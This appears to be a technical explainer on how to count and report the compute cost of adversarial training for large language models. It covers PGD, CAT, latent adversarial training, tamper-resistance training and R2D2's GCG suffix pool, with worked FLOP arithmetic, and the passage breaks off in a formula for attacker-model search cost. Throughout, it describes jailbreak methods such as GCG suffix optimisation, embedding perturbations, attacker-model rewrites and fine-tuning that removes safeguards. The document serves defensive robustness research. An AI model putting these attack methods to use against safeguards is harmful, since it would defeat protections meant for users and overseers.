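# Measuring and Reporting the Compute Cost of Adversarial Training for Large Models

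## Adversarial training and where its extra compute comes from

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Ordinary training shows the model examples and adjusts it until its answers improve. Adversarial training first alters each example so that the model gets it wrong, then adjusts the model on the altered version. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A carefully built prompt (a "jailbreak") can often get around these models' safety training.

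Adversarial training can work very well. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then appended short strings of text chosen to flip its classification. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of test attacks that obtain the forbidden behaviour, was 97% before the defence and 2% after one of the less compute-intensive forms of adversarial training. The extra compute goes into finding the altered examples. They aren't available in advance, so the training run has to find them for this particular model in its current state, which means running the model many times before each update.

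### Passes, weights and updates

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. The layers' outputs are called activations. Each layer transforms its input using parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters. A forward pass is one run of the model on an input, from tokens to prediction.

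Training also requires working out which way to change each weight. A loss function scores the prediction with a single number, which is high when the prediction is bad. A backward pass then goes back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each quantity of interest. In training, those quantities include all the weights being trained, and the backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. A model update is the change to the weights that follows a training backward pass. An attack doesn't change the weights and needs only the gradient for whatever it is altering, so it can use an input-gradient backward pass, which takes less compute.

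The defences discussed here are all forms of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data. Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can freeze them all and train a small added set called an adapter (LoRA is a widely used design). Adversarial training can make a model refuse everything, so many defences also train on utility data, which are ordinary unattacked examples such as everyday conversations. These examples need forward and backward passes too, so the reported compute should include them.

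### One iteration, step by step

In mathematical form, adversarial training is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out in 2017. For a dataset of $n$ examples it amounts to:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in T(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

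Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is the attack's change to $x_i$, and $T(x_i)$ is the set of permitted changes. For an image, this set might contain every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. For each example, the attack finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss, and training chooses the weights that minimize the average of these losses over the $n$ examples in the dataset. We drop the index $i$ when discussing a single example.

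Someone attacking a chatbot usually wants a particular harmful text, not just any wrong answer. For language models, Xhonneux and colleagues therefore replace the inner maximisation with a search for the $\delta$ that makes a chosen harmful continuation, $\hat{y}$, as likely as possible. The outer minimisation then makes a safe reply more likely under that attack and $\hat{y}$ less likely.

For a large network no one can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it in small steps. The defence that Xhonneux and colleagues call CAT shows the order of events. The program draws an example from its dataset, consisting of a harmful request, a harmful continuation and a safe reply, and enters the inner loop. It runs a forward pass on the perturbed request to see how likely the harmful continuation is. It runs an input-gradient backward pass to see how that likelihood responds to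 each number in $\delta$, and moves $\delta$ a short distance in the helpful direction:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $\delta$ has now left the permitted set, the program pulls it back to the edge. All this makes up one attack step, and the whole procedure goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD). CAT takes ten such steps, so $K = 10$, and the weights do not move during any of them. Only then does the model update come: a forward pass on the attacked request, a training backward pass, and a single change to the weights. The program throws $\delta$ away. The next time this request comes up the model will be a different one, the old perturbation may have stopped working, and the inner loop has to start again.

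Without an attack, each example takes one forward and one backward pass per weight update. With ten attack steps, it takes eleven of each. Xhonneux and colleagues say that their ten steps increase training time "by an order of magnitude", which roughly matches this count. The match isn't exact because passes differ in how much compute they use and utility examples skip the attack steps.

He and colleagues divide the compute used in adversarial training into two parts, updating many parameters and repeatedly running the full model to generate attacks. They estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, a defence described below. Counting passes alone would give a larger share, partly because a backward pass takes more computation in training than in an attack, and partly because their version also trains on the unattacked example.

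People often use adapters when training is too expensive. An adapter reduces the work of updating weights but does very little for the inner loop, which still has to run every perturbation forward and backward through the whole frozen model. Training fewer weights doesn't always mean using less compute. In He and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, CAT trained 0.56% of the parameters and used 184.5 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs, here always a count and never a speed) per training step, while latent adversarial training changed every parameter and used 167.0 trillion.

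### Where the attack acts

The inner loop can alter different things, and the choice does a great deal to set its price.

The most realistic target is the input text, since that is what a real attacker types. It is also the most awkward to attack because tokens are discrete. The attack can't change them gradually, so it has to propose replacements and test them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) does this for a suffix added to the prompt, trying many candidate tokens at each step. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a defence that trains a model on a pool of GCG suffixes and keeps improving those suffixes during training. Reusing suffixes saves compute, which matters because one GCG test case against a model with seven billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

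The token embeddings, one layer further in, are lists of numbers, so an attack can change them by any small amount. CAT attacks them with PGD and trains on the perturbed embeddings together with utility data. CAPO, a related method, uses the same attack but needs no utility data because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text that a user could type, so the defence depends on resistance to them carrying over to real prompts. Resistance largely carried over in experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, but an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite prompts still often succeeded against two of their CAT-trained models.

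Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations at intermediate layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to remove hidden triggers and to resist kinds of attack not seen in training. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), LAT is useful because it may expose a weakness without anyone having to find an input that triggers it. The perturbations in the early version pushed the model away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed the model towards a specific harmful answer, and settled on attacking four evenly spaced layers at once.

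Finally, an attacker who can download a model can change its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to remove the usual safeguards. Their defence, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning run in an inner loop, then updates the model in an outer loop to try to make such runs fail. Both loops change weights, but only the outer loop's changes are kept, so "training steps" could refer to either loop unless the report specifies which.

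These targets can be combined. *MixAT* (2025) uses both the faster continuous attacks and the slower discrete ones, on the grounds that training on either kind alone leaves the model vulnerable to some attacks. Such a method has two inner loops that need very different amounts of compute, so a single figure for $K$ would describe neither.

### When two papers both say "ten times cheaper"

Three quantities help in comparing such methods. The search cost is all the compute that a training run uses to find attacks. The defence compute is the search cost plus the compute used for model updates. The overhead ratio is the defence compute divided by the compute of a named reference run. Many of the difficulties arise with this ratio because authors can choose the reference run, which might be an older defence, plain fine-tuning, or a no-attack control that uses the same data, loss and number of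 updates with the inner loop switched off.

Suppose two papers each claim that their defence needs a tenth of the compute of earlier defences. For simplicity, assume that each model update uses one example, and count one forward pass plus one backward pass as one unit of compute, whatever the passes are for.

The first paper counts only attack steps. Its reference run makes 1,000 updates with 20 attack steps each, and its new method makes 1,000 updates with 2 each, so the new method uses a tenth of the attack steps, as claimed. But each update uses one unit of compute, and so does each attack step. The totals are therefore 21,000 units for the reference run and 3,000 for the new method, a sevenfold reduction.

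The second paper reports the number of model updates. Its reference run makes 1,000 updates with 2 attack steps each, while its own method makes 100 updates with 50 attack steps each, so the headline number again falls by a factor of ten. That count is correct, as was the first paper's, but total compute rises from 3,000 units to 5,100, an increase of 70%. Compared with the first paper's reference run, the same method would use about a quarter of the compute.

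In published comparisons, the reported reduction in compute depends on both the unit of measurement and the reference method. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their strongest defence, which combines LAT with attacks on the embeddings, with R2D2 on the same model. Their method used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, so the two measures of the same comparison differ by a factor of about twenty. The choice of reference can matter just as much. He and colleagues report that their method uses an average of 29.6% fewer FLOPs per training step than LAT with every weight trained. By their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, it uses 16% less compute than LAT and about 27 times less than R2D2.

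### Who uses the figures

Developers need compute cost figures to decide whether to use a defence and how much of it to use. That decision is harder because attackers can also increase their compute. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that, for all the model sizes they studied, attacks succeed more often when attacker and defender both double their compute. A developer who wants to maintain a given level of robustness therefore has to expect to add compute more than once, and needs to know how much each increment requires. Much of the evidence comes from small models. Xhonneux and colleagues tested models of up to seven billion parameters, and say that they lacked the compute to try 70 billion. Anyone planning for a larger model has to extrapolate from their ratios, and any error in a ratio carries over into the compute budget.

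Researchers use the same figures to rank methods. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness experiments, records each attack's model queries, elapsed time and FLOPs as separate figures, because combining them would hide which attacks are efficient under which conditions. The toolbox covers attacks used for testing, but the same reasoning applies to an inner loop, which is also an attack. Papers also reuse earlier papers' counting methods. Sheshadri and colleagues followed Xhonneux and colleagues in adding up forward and backward passes and ignoring how many of them the hardware can process at once.

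## The cost of one training step with a gradient-based attack

Passes differ in how much arithmetic they take, so counting operations gives a better estimate of compute than counting passes. For a language model, the number of operations in each kind of pass follows from how the layers work.

### Operations in one pass

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying activations by weight matrices. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, or about $2NT$ for $T$ tokens.

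A training backward pass involves two multiplications at each layer. Multiplying the incoming gradient by the layer's weights gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below uses. Multiplying the incoming gradient by the layer's input activations gives the gradient for the weights, which the model update uses. Each multiplication takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so a training backward pass takes about $4NT$ operations. An attack's backward pass takes about $2NT$ operations without the multiplications for the weight gradients.

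He and colleagues use these three figures in their compute estimates, following an approximation that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Everything else about the cost of a PGD step is arithmetic from there. One attack step is a forward pass plus an input-gradient backward pass, or $4NT$. The model update that follows is a forward pass plus a training backward pass, or $6NT$. With $K$ attack steps, full fine-tuning on one attacked example costs

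$$4KNT + 6NT = (4K+6)\,NT.$$

The same update without an attack costs $6NT$, so the overhead ratio is

$$\frac{4K+6}{6} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}.$$

Each attack step adds two-thirds of the cost of an ordinary training step. Ten of them make the step 7.7 times as expensive.

### The "K + 1" rule

The usual rule of thumb gives a higher figure. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimated that training with $K$ attack steps takes roughly $K+1$ times the computation of ordinary training. They reasoned that computing the gradient for the image takes about as much computation as computing the gradient for the weights. Each attack step would then take the same computation as an ordinary training step, $6NT$, making the ratio $(6K+6)/6 = K+1$. For full fine-tuning, this ratio is right only when each attack step also computes the weight gradients.

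A programmer can easily make an attack compute unneeded weight gradients by accident. In PyTorch, a common machine learning library, the standard backward call computes gradients for every trainable weight. Unless the programmer asks for the gradient of the perturbation alone, the program computes a full set of weight gradients at each attack step and then discards them. With ten attack steps, this raises the compute per example from $46NT$ to $66NT$, an increase of 43%, without changing the perturbations or the trained model.

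Other papers round the rule differently. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes adversarial training as typically $K$ times slower than standard training. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with 40 attack steps takes about 40 times as much compute as regular training, whereas the operation count gives 28. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2026) gives a figure of around ten times for ten steps. It also estimates that an attack of 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as running the model once, or two forward passes per step. At that rate, ten steps and an update take the compute of 23 forward passes, against 3 for ordinary training. This works out to 7.7 times as much, so the paper's two estimates assume different amounts of compute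 per attack step.

Shafahi and colleagues reported training times on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, training with two attack steps took 2,053, and training with seven took 5,157. The five additional steps therefore added an average of 621 minutes each, or 77% of an ordinary run. This is between the 67% that the operation count predicts and the 100% that the $K+1$ rule predicts. Running time doesn't track operations exactly, so we can't tell from these times which gradients the code computed.

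### What an adapter saves

With an adapter, an ordinary training step costs less. The backward pass still has to travel down through the frozen layers to reach the adapter's weights in the lower ones, but it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights themselves. The adapter's own weights usually number under 1% of the total and add almost nothing. An ordinary step therefore costs about $2NT + 2NT = 4NT$. An attack step also costs $4NT$, as it did before, and the overhead ratio becomes

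$$\frac{4K+4}{4} = K+1.$$

The rule of thumb does hold for adapters, because they reduce the compute for an ordinary step to that of an attack step. Shafahi and colleagues had instead assumed that an attack step takes as much compute as an ordinary step without adapters.

Take a model with $N = 8$ billion parameters and an example of $T = 512$ tokens, so that $NT$ is about 4.1 trillion, and let the attack take ten steps. All the figures in this table are arithmetic:

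| | Ordinary step | Step with ten attack steps | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $6NT$ = 24.6 trillion FLOPs | $46NT$ = 188.4 trillion FLOPs | 7.7 |
| Adapter | $4NT$ = 16.4 trillion FLOPs | $44NT$ = 180.2 trillion FLOPs | 11 |

The adapter cuts the compute for an ordinary step by a third but for an attacked step by only about 4%, because the inner loop uses $40NT$ either way. The adapter therefore raises the overhead ratio from 7.7 to 11, even though it reduces total compute. Ranking the two runs by overhead ratio alone would wrongly suggest that the adapter run uses more compute.

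### Losses on both clean and attacked copies

The formulas so far apply when each update uses only the attacked version of an example. Many defences also compute a loss on the original version to keep ordinary performance from falling. The original version needs its own forward and backward passes, which add $6NT$ in full fine-tuning and $4NT$ with an adapter.

He et al. count CAT in this way. Their version trains an adapter on a clean and an attacked copy of each example, so a step takes $(4K+8)NT$ FLOPs, plus a very small term for the adapter's weights. With $K = 10$, that is $48NT$. They use $N = 7.50$ billion for Llama-3.1-8B, which works out to 184.3 trillion FLOPs for 512 tokens. They report 184.5 trillion. The difference comes from rounding $N$ and leaving out the adapter.

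The choice of reference run also matters more when there is a second loss. The overhead ratio of this step works out to 12 against ordinary adapter tuning, which processes one copy and takes $4NT$. It falls to 6 against a no-attack control, which keeps the same loss and so processes two copies, taking $8NT$ in total.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked through such a count for image classifiers. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with ten PGD steps and a loss function called TRADES. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against robustness by comparing the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image. Taking one forward pass as the unit, their count for one training iteration is:

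| Part of the iteration | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and an input-gradient backward pass | 20 |
| A forward pass on the clean image, whose output the attack uses | 1 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images for the loss | 2 |
| Training backward pass through both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary training iteration takes about 3 units of compute, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, so the adversarial iteration, at 27 units, takes nine times as much. PyTorch's operation counter also gave 27 units.

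A defence with ten attack steps and a loss on the attacked image alone would take 23 units, or 7.7 times ordinary training. TRADES adds the other four units, with two clean forward passes and a backward pass through a second image. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a more efficient program could skip one of the clean passes by reusing the clean output from the attack, which would reduce the total from 27 units to 26.

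Their networks apply the same weights at many positions in an image, so a forward pass takes far more than two operations per weight, and $2NT$ would be wrong as an absolute count. But whatever the size of the matrices, a training backward pass still needs about two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, and a backward pass that computes only the input gradient needs about one. We can therefore use ratios from an image model, but not totals, to inform an estimate for a language model.

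### Attacks that start partway up the network

An attack on the embeddings has to send its gradient all the way down the network. In latent adversarial training the perturbation sits at a higher layer, and the backward pass can stop there. For an attack at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, He and colleagues take the fraction of layers that the backward pass crosses to be

$$\rho_l = \frac{L-l-1}{L},$$

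so an attack step costs $2NT + 2\rho_l NT$.

Their LAT baseline for Llama-3.1-8B runs an eight-step attack on layer 4 of 32, so $\rho_l = 27/32$. The inner loop uses $29.5NT$ FLOPs. Outside it, the program runs three forward passes, which use $6NT$ in total: one on the clean copy, one on the attacked copy and one to record the shape of the activations. The training backward passes for the two copies use another $8NT$. The total of $43.5NT$ comes to 167.0 trillion FLOPs, the figure they report.

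Even though CAT trained an adapter and LAT trained every weight, CAT used more compute in the comparison because it took ten attack steps and LAT took eight. With eight steps each, LAT would use more compute, at $43.5NT$ to CAT's $40NT$ (our calculation).

A small trainable module can also shorten the backward pass of the model update if it sits at a single layer. The method of He and colleagues places one at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B and trains nothing below it. By their formula, an update on two copies takes about $6.9NT$, compared with $8NT$ for an adapter spread through all the layers. This saving is minor compared with the inner loop, which takes $29.5NT$.

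Attacks at higher layers allow a further saving that He and colleagues' formula doesn't include. Changing the activations at layer $l$ doesn't affect the layers below, and the weights stay fixed throughout the inner loop. The program can therefore run the lower layers once, store their output and start every later forward pass from layer $l$. This reduces the compute for an attack step to about $4\rho_l NT$. For an attack at layer 16 of 32, that is $1.9NT$ instead of $4NT$, and a full fine-tuning step with ten attack steps takes about 4.1 times the compute of an ordinary step instead of 7.7 (arithmetic). At layer 4 there are fewer layers to skip, so the saving is only 6% of the compute for the whole training step. When an attack perturbs several layers at once, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT, the program can skip only the layers below the lowest perturbed one.

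An attack that perturbs only the end of an input can also avoid recomputing the earlier tokens. In models like Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The LAT baseline from He and colleagues perturbs only the last 20 tokens of each input, so in a 512-token input the other 492 keep the same activations throughout the attack. A program that stored the activations the last 20 tokens need from the earlier ones would have to rerun only about 4% of the tokens at each attack step. By arithmetic that leaves out the work of reading the stored activations, this could cut the inner loop from $29.5NT$ to little more than $1NT$. The published formula counts all 512 tokens. When an attack perturbs a chatbot user's whole request, almost every token comes after the first change, so this shortcut saves very little.

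### Mixing in ordinary examples

Defences that train on utility data attack only some of their examples. If $p$ is the attacked share, the average cost per example in full fine-tuning is $(6+4Kp)NT$, and the overhead ratios become

$$1 + \frac{2Kp}{3} \;\text{ for full fine-tuning,} \qquad 1 + Kp \;\text{ with an adapter.}$$

If the program attacks one example in eight, with ten steps each, the calculated ratio falls from 7.7 to 1.83 for full fine-tuning and from 11 to 2.25 for an adapter. Each attack takes as much compute as before. The ratio falls because the reference run now includes seven ordinary examples for every attacked one.

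A paper could therefore report that the same defence takes 11 times as much compute as ordinary training, or 2.25 times as much, depending on whether the figure is for an attacked example or the whole run. A developer setting a budget needs the figure for the whole run. The figure per attacked example is more useful for comparing attacks, since a developer can change the data mixture without changing the attack.

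Strictly, $p$ should be a share of tokens, because compute depends on tokens and examples differ in length. If one example in eight is attacked, but ordinary conversations are four times as long as the attacked requests, then attacked examples contain only one token in 29. The full fine-tuning ratio then works out to 1.23 instead of 1.83.

### Reusing gradients

Taking fewer attack steps is the simplest way to reduce the inner loop's compute, but the model may then learn to resist only weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them with a 40-step attack. The model trained with 40 attack steps classified 96.56% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 42.39% for the model trained with five. Results like this led researchers to look for ways to keep many perturbation updates while running fewer full passes.

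"Free" adversarial training, from Shafahi and colleagues, uses one backward pass to compute both the input gradient for the attack and the weight gradients for the training update. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, explains that this works because the two calculations overlap almost entirely. A training backward pass already computes gradients through every layer, and extending it from the first layer to the input takes very little extra computation.

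The program draws a batch of examples, adds the current perturbation, and runs one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass gives gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, and the program uses them to update both. It runs this procedure, called a replay, $m$ times in all on the same batch, then carries the perturbation over as the starting point for the next batch. Each replay takes about $6NT$ FLOPs per example, the same as an ordinary training step. Unlike in PGD, the weights change after every step of the attack, so each perturbation update uses a gradient from a slightly older model.

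Replaying each minibatch $m$ times would by itself multiply training compute by $m$. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by dividing the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset, by $m$. The method is called free because the total number of training steps stays the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes, free training with eight replays took 785, and training with seven PGD steps took 5,418. Against a 20-step attack, the free model classified 46.8% of images correctly and the PGD model 45.8%. On clean images, the free model was slightly less accurate, at 86.0% compared with 87.3%, and free models trained with more replays had lower clean accuracy.

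YOPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes a different shortcut. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. The program therefore runs one full forward and backward pass, and records $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. It then holds $g$ fixed while it updates the perturbation $n$ times, using only the first layer, $f_0$:

$$\delta^{s+1} = \delta^{s} + \alpha\, g\cdot\nabla_{\delta} f_0(x+\delta^{s}).$$

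After $n$ of these updates, $g$ is out of date and another full pass replaces it. YOPO-$m$-$n$ makes $m$ full passes and $m\times n$ perturbation updates. It updates the model with the sum of the weight gradients from all the full passes, so every full pass contributes to training the model as well as to the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that free training is essentially YOPO with $n = 1$, except that free training updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO updates them only after it has finished with the batch.

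Both methods change what happens in an epoch. Writing $2NT$ for the cost of a forward pass on one example, whatever the network, one epoch compares as follows (arithmetic):

| Method | Cost per example in one epoch | Weight updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $6NT$ | 1 |
| PGD with 7 attack steps | $34NT$ | 1 |
| Free training with 8 replays | $48NT$ | 8 |
| YOPO-5-3 | $30NT$, plus 15 updates through the first layer | 1, from five summed gradients |

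An epoch of free training with eight replays takes more compute than an epoch of seven-step PGD. Free training uses less compute overall only because it runs for fewer epochs. Later papers use both methods, and how they count epochs can be unclear. *SORA* (2026) uses free training as a baseline, with eight replays and ten epochs. That run takes as much compute as 80 ordinary epochs if the ten epochs are passes through the data, but only as much as ten if the count already includes the replays. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free training to produce all the models it calls adversarially trained, so the PGD formula would give the wrong compute estimate for them.

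The number of epochs also complicates the time savings reported for YOPO. Zhang and colleagues note that YOPO-5-3 and five-step PGD cost about the same per epoch, and the operation counts are close, at a little over $30NT$ for YOPO-5-3 and $26NT$ for PGD. Yet on a large CIFAR-10 network, five-step PGD took 1,574 minutes to train and YOPO-5-3 took 476. This threefold difference must come from the number of epochs or from the implementation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO may need fewer epochs because it uses every pass to update the weights. YOPO-5-3 was also 5.7 times faster than ten-step PGD, which gave similar robustness, although the operation counts imply that ten-step PGD costs only about 1.5 times as much per epoch.

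Wong and colleagues count an epoch with a single-step attack and a separate model update as two ordinary epochs, by the $K+1$ rule. If the attack's backward pass computed only input gradients, the count would be 1.67 by our arithmetic.

Training can also reuse the perturbations themselves. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next, so the attack builds on earlier steps and $K$ in the formulas is smaller. Each attack step takes as much compute as before, and the program has to store a perturbation for every example.

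*Adversarial Training for Free!* and *You Only Propagate Once* included no experiments on language models, and sharing gradients can fail even for images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that a naive version made training unstable. The paper suggests that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch of images, because the attack and the model update used different averages. Large language models generally normalise each token separately, so this problem shouldn't arise. Replays might instead cause overfitting, since fine-tuning often uses a small dataset and few updates, and the model would train several times in a row on the same batch of harmful requests.

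### Where the approximation breaks down

The $2NT$ estimate assumes that every parameter takes part in one multiplication per token. The input embeddings don't, because the model just looks up one row of the embedding table for each token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so the table holds about 0.53 billion parameters, and including it overstates the operations by about 7%. The output matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, is the same size but does take part in multiplications. He and colleagues replaced that matrix with a two-way classifier, which is why they used 7.50 billion parameters for a model with about eight billion.

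In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them, so $N$ should be the number of parameters active for one token. If 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters are active, using the full count would overstate the compute tenfold. Neither correction has much effect on an overhead ratio, because $N$ appears in both the defence and the reference run and cancels out. The perturbation may change which blocks a token passes through, but it usually doesn't increase how many.

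Long inputs change the ratio as well as the total. In attention, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. This computation multiplies activations by other activations, so $N$ doesn't include it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it adds less than 1% to the compute of a forward pass over 512 tokens, but about 54% at 32,768 tokens (arithmetic).

An attack's backward pass can't skip any of this additional work, because both factors in each multiplication depend on the input and the attack needs gradients for both, as training does. For the attention part of the computation, an attack step therefore takes as much compute as a full training step, and the $K+1$ rule applies even when every weight is trainable. As inputs get longer, the ratio for full fine-tuning moves from $(4K+6)/6$ towards $K+1$. With ten attack steps on the eight-billion-parameter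 model, it rises from 7.7 at 512 tokens to about 8.8 at 32,768 (arithmetic).

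## Attacks that search over text, use another model or change the weights

A PGD step takes two passes through the model. A step of GCG, the attack in R2D2's inner loop, takes hundreds, mostly to test suffixes that it then discards.

### One step of GCG

GCG comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Each step starts with a forward pass and an input-gradient backward pass, which together estimate how the loss would change if a different token replaced each token of the suffix. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The program therefore builds $B$ candidate suffixes from the promising swaps, runs a forward pass on each, and keeps the best. The cost of one step is

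$$2NT + 2NT + 2BNT = 2(B+2)\,NT.$$

With $B = 512$, the setting that *MixAT* lists for its test attacks, a GCG step takes $1{,}028NT$ operations, 257 times as many as a PGD step. Five GCG steps take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, while ten PGD steps take 10 of each. GCG therefore needs 128.5 times as many passes, and the ratio of operations is the same ($5{,}140NT$ to $40NT$).

Over 99% of the passes are used to test candidates, so a faster gradient computation would save almost nothing. Cutting $B$ from 512 to 64 would reduce the compute per step nearly eightfold, but the best swap found is likely to be worse. The program can also store the activations for the harmful request, which every candidate shares. If the request takes up 60 of 100 tokens, each candidate's forward pass only has to process the other 40 tokens.

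A defence can also skip the candidate tests. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. One of their training attacks was a single step of HotFlip, an older method that also uses gradients to choose token swaps. If the program applies the suggested swaps without testing alternatives, the step uses about $4NT$ of compute, the same as a PGD step. Their test attacks used far more, scoring 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 forward passes per text. They found that weaker test attacks could make a model look more robust than it was, so using less compute for the training attack doesn't reduce the compute needed for evaluation.

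### R2D2's pool of suffixes

*HarmBench* reports that GCG takes 20 A100-minutes per test case. R2D2 attacks eight test cases before each of its 500 model updates, so running GCG from scratch each time would take about 1,333 A100-hours. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours, including the model updates.

The saving comes from the pool, which starts with 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt and the harmful text that the attack tries to obtain. Each iteration goes as follows:

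1. The program draws eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. It improves each one with five GCG steps against the current model, and the improved versions stay in the pool.
3. It computes three losses. The first makes the harmful text less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third is an ordinary training loss on utility data.
4. It updates the model on the sum of the three losses.

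After every 50 updates, the program resets a random 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied. With $n$ cases per update, $m$ GCG steps per case and $B = 512$, the search cost per update is

$$nm\cdot 2(B+2)\,NT = 8\cdot 5\cdot 1{,}028\,NT = 41{,}120\,NT.$$

Training on the eight cases takes very little compute compared with the search. Each case needs one forward and one training backward pass for the harmful text and another pair for the refusal, for a total of $96NT$ across all eight. Adding 1,000 utility examples of the same length would add $6{,}000NT$, and the search would still account for 87% of the total.

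The whole run contains 20,000 GCG steps, spread over about 500 test cases (the starting pool plus the 36 replacements at each reset), so each case gets an average of 40 steps. The test attacks in *MixAT* run for 500 steps. Even with so few steps per case, the trained R2D2 model resists GCG well. In *HarmBench*, GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as those that use a second language model to rewrite the request.

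The pool carries partly optimized suffixes from one update to the next, so the compute per update doesn't measure attack strength. The search uses $41{,}120NT$ of compute at every update, but the suffixes in the first update have had only five search steps. By the start of the last 50 updates, an average case in the pool has had about 38. A run that stopped after 50 updates would use the same compute per update as the full run, but would train only on weak suffixes, with about 11 steps each by the end.

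The cost per update can also change with the length of training, if the program prepares the pool beforehand. *MixAT* describes one such defence, Adversarial Tuning, which computes candidate suffixes in advance and refines only some of them. If preparation takes $S$ steps for each of $P$ cases and training then makes $M$ updates, the search cost per update is

$$2(B+2)\,NT\left(nm + \frac{PS}{M}\right).$$

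If R2D2 had prepared each of its 180 cases with 500 GCG steps, the search compute would average about $226{,}000NT$ per update over 500 updates, but about $60{,}000NT$ over 5,000 updates with the same attack and pool. A compute report should therefore give the preparation compute and the number of updates separately.

R2D2's published settings don't fully explain its running time. If the 20 minutes in *HarmBench* cover 500 GCG steps, one step takes 2.4 seconds and 20,000 steps take about 13 A100-hours, about a tenth of the 128 A100-hours the run used. Model updates and slow communication between GPUs might explain part of the difference. The run may also have used different settings, since *MixAT* lists R2D2 with 2,000 training steps and *HarmBench* gives 500.

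### Attacker models and judges

Many attacks use a language model to rewrite the harmful request, for example as a role-play or a question from a researcher. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and often a third model, the judge, decides whether the answer is harmful. Most attempts against a well-defended model fail, and a program that trains only on successes discards the rest. The search cost for each prompt that it keeps is

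$$a\,\big[2N_A(T_c+T_p) + 2N(T_p+T_r) + 2N_J(T_j+T_v)\big] + \frac{C_A}{E}.$$

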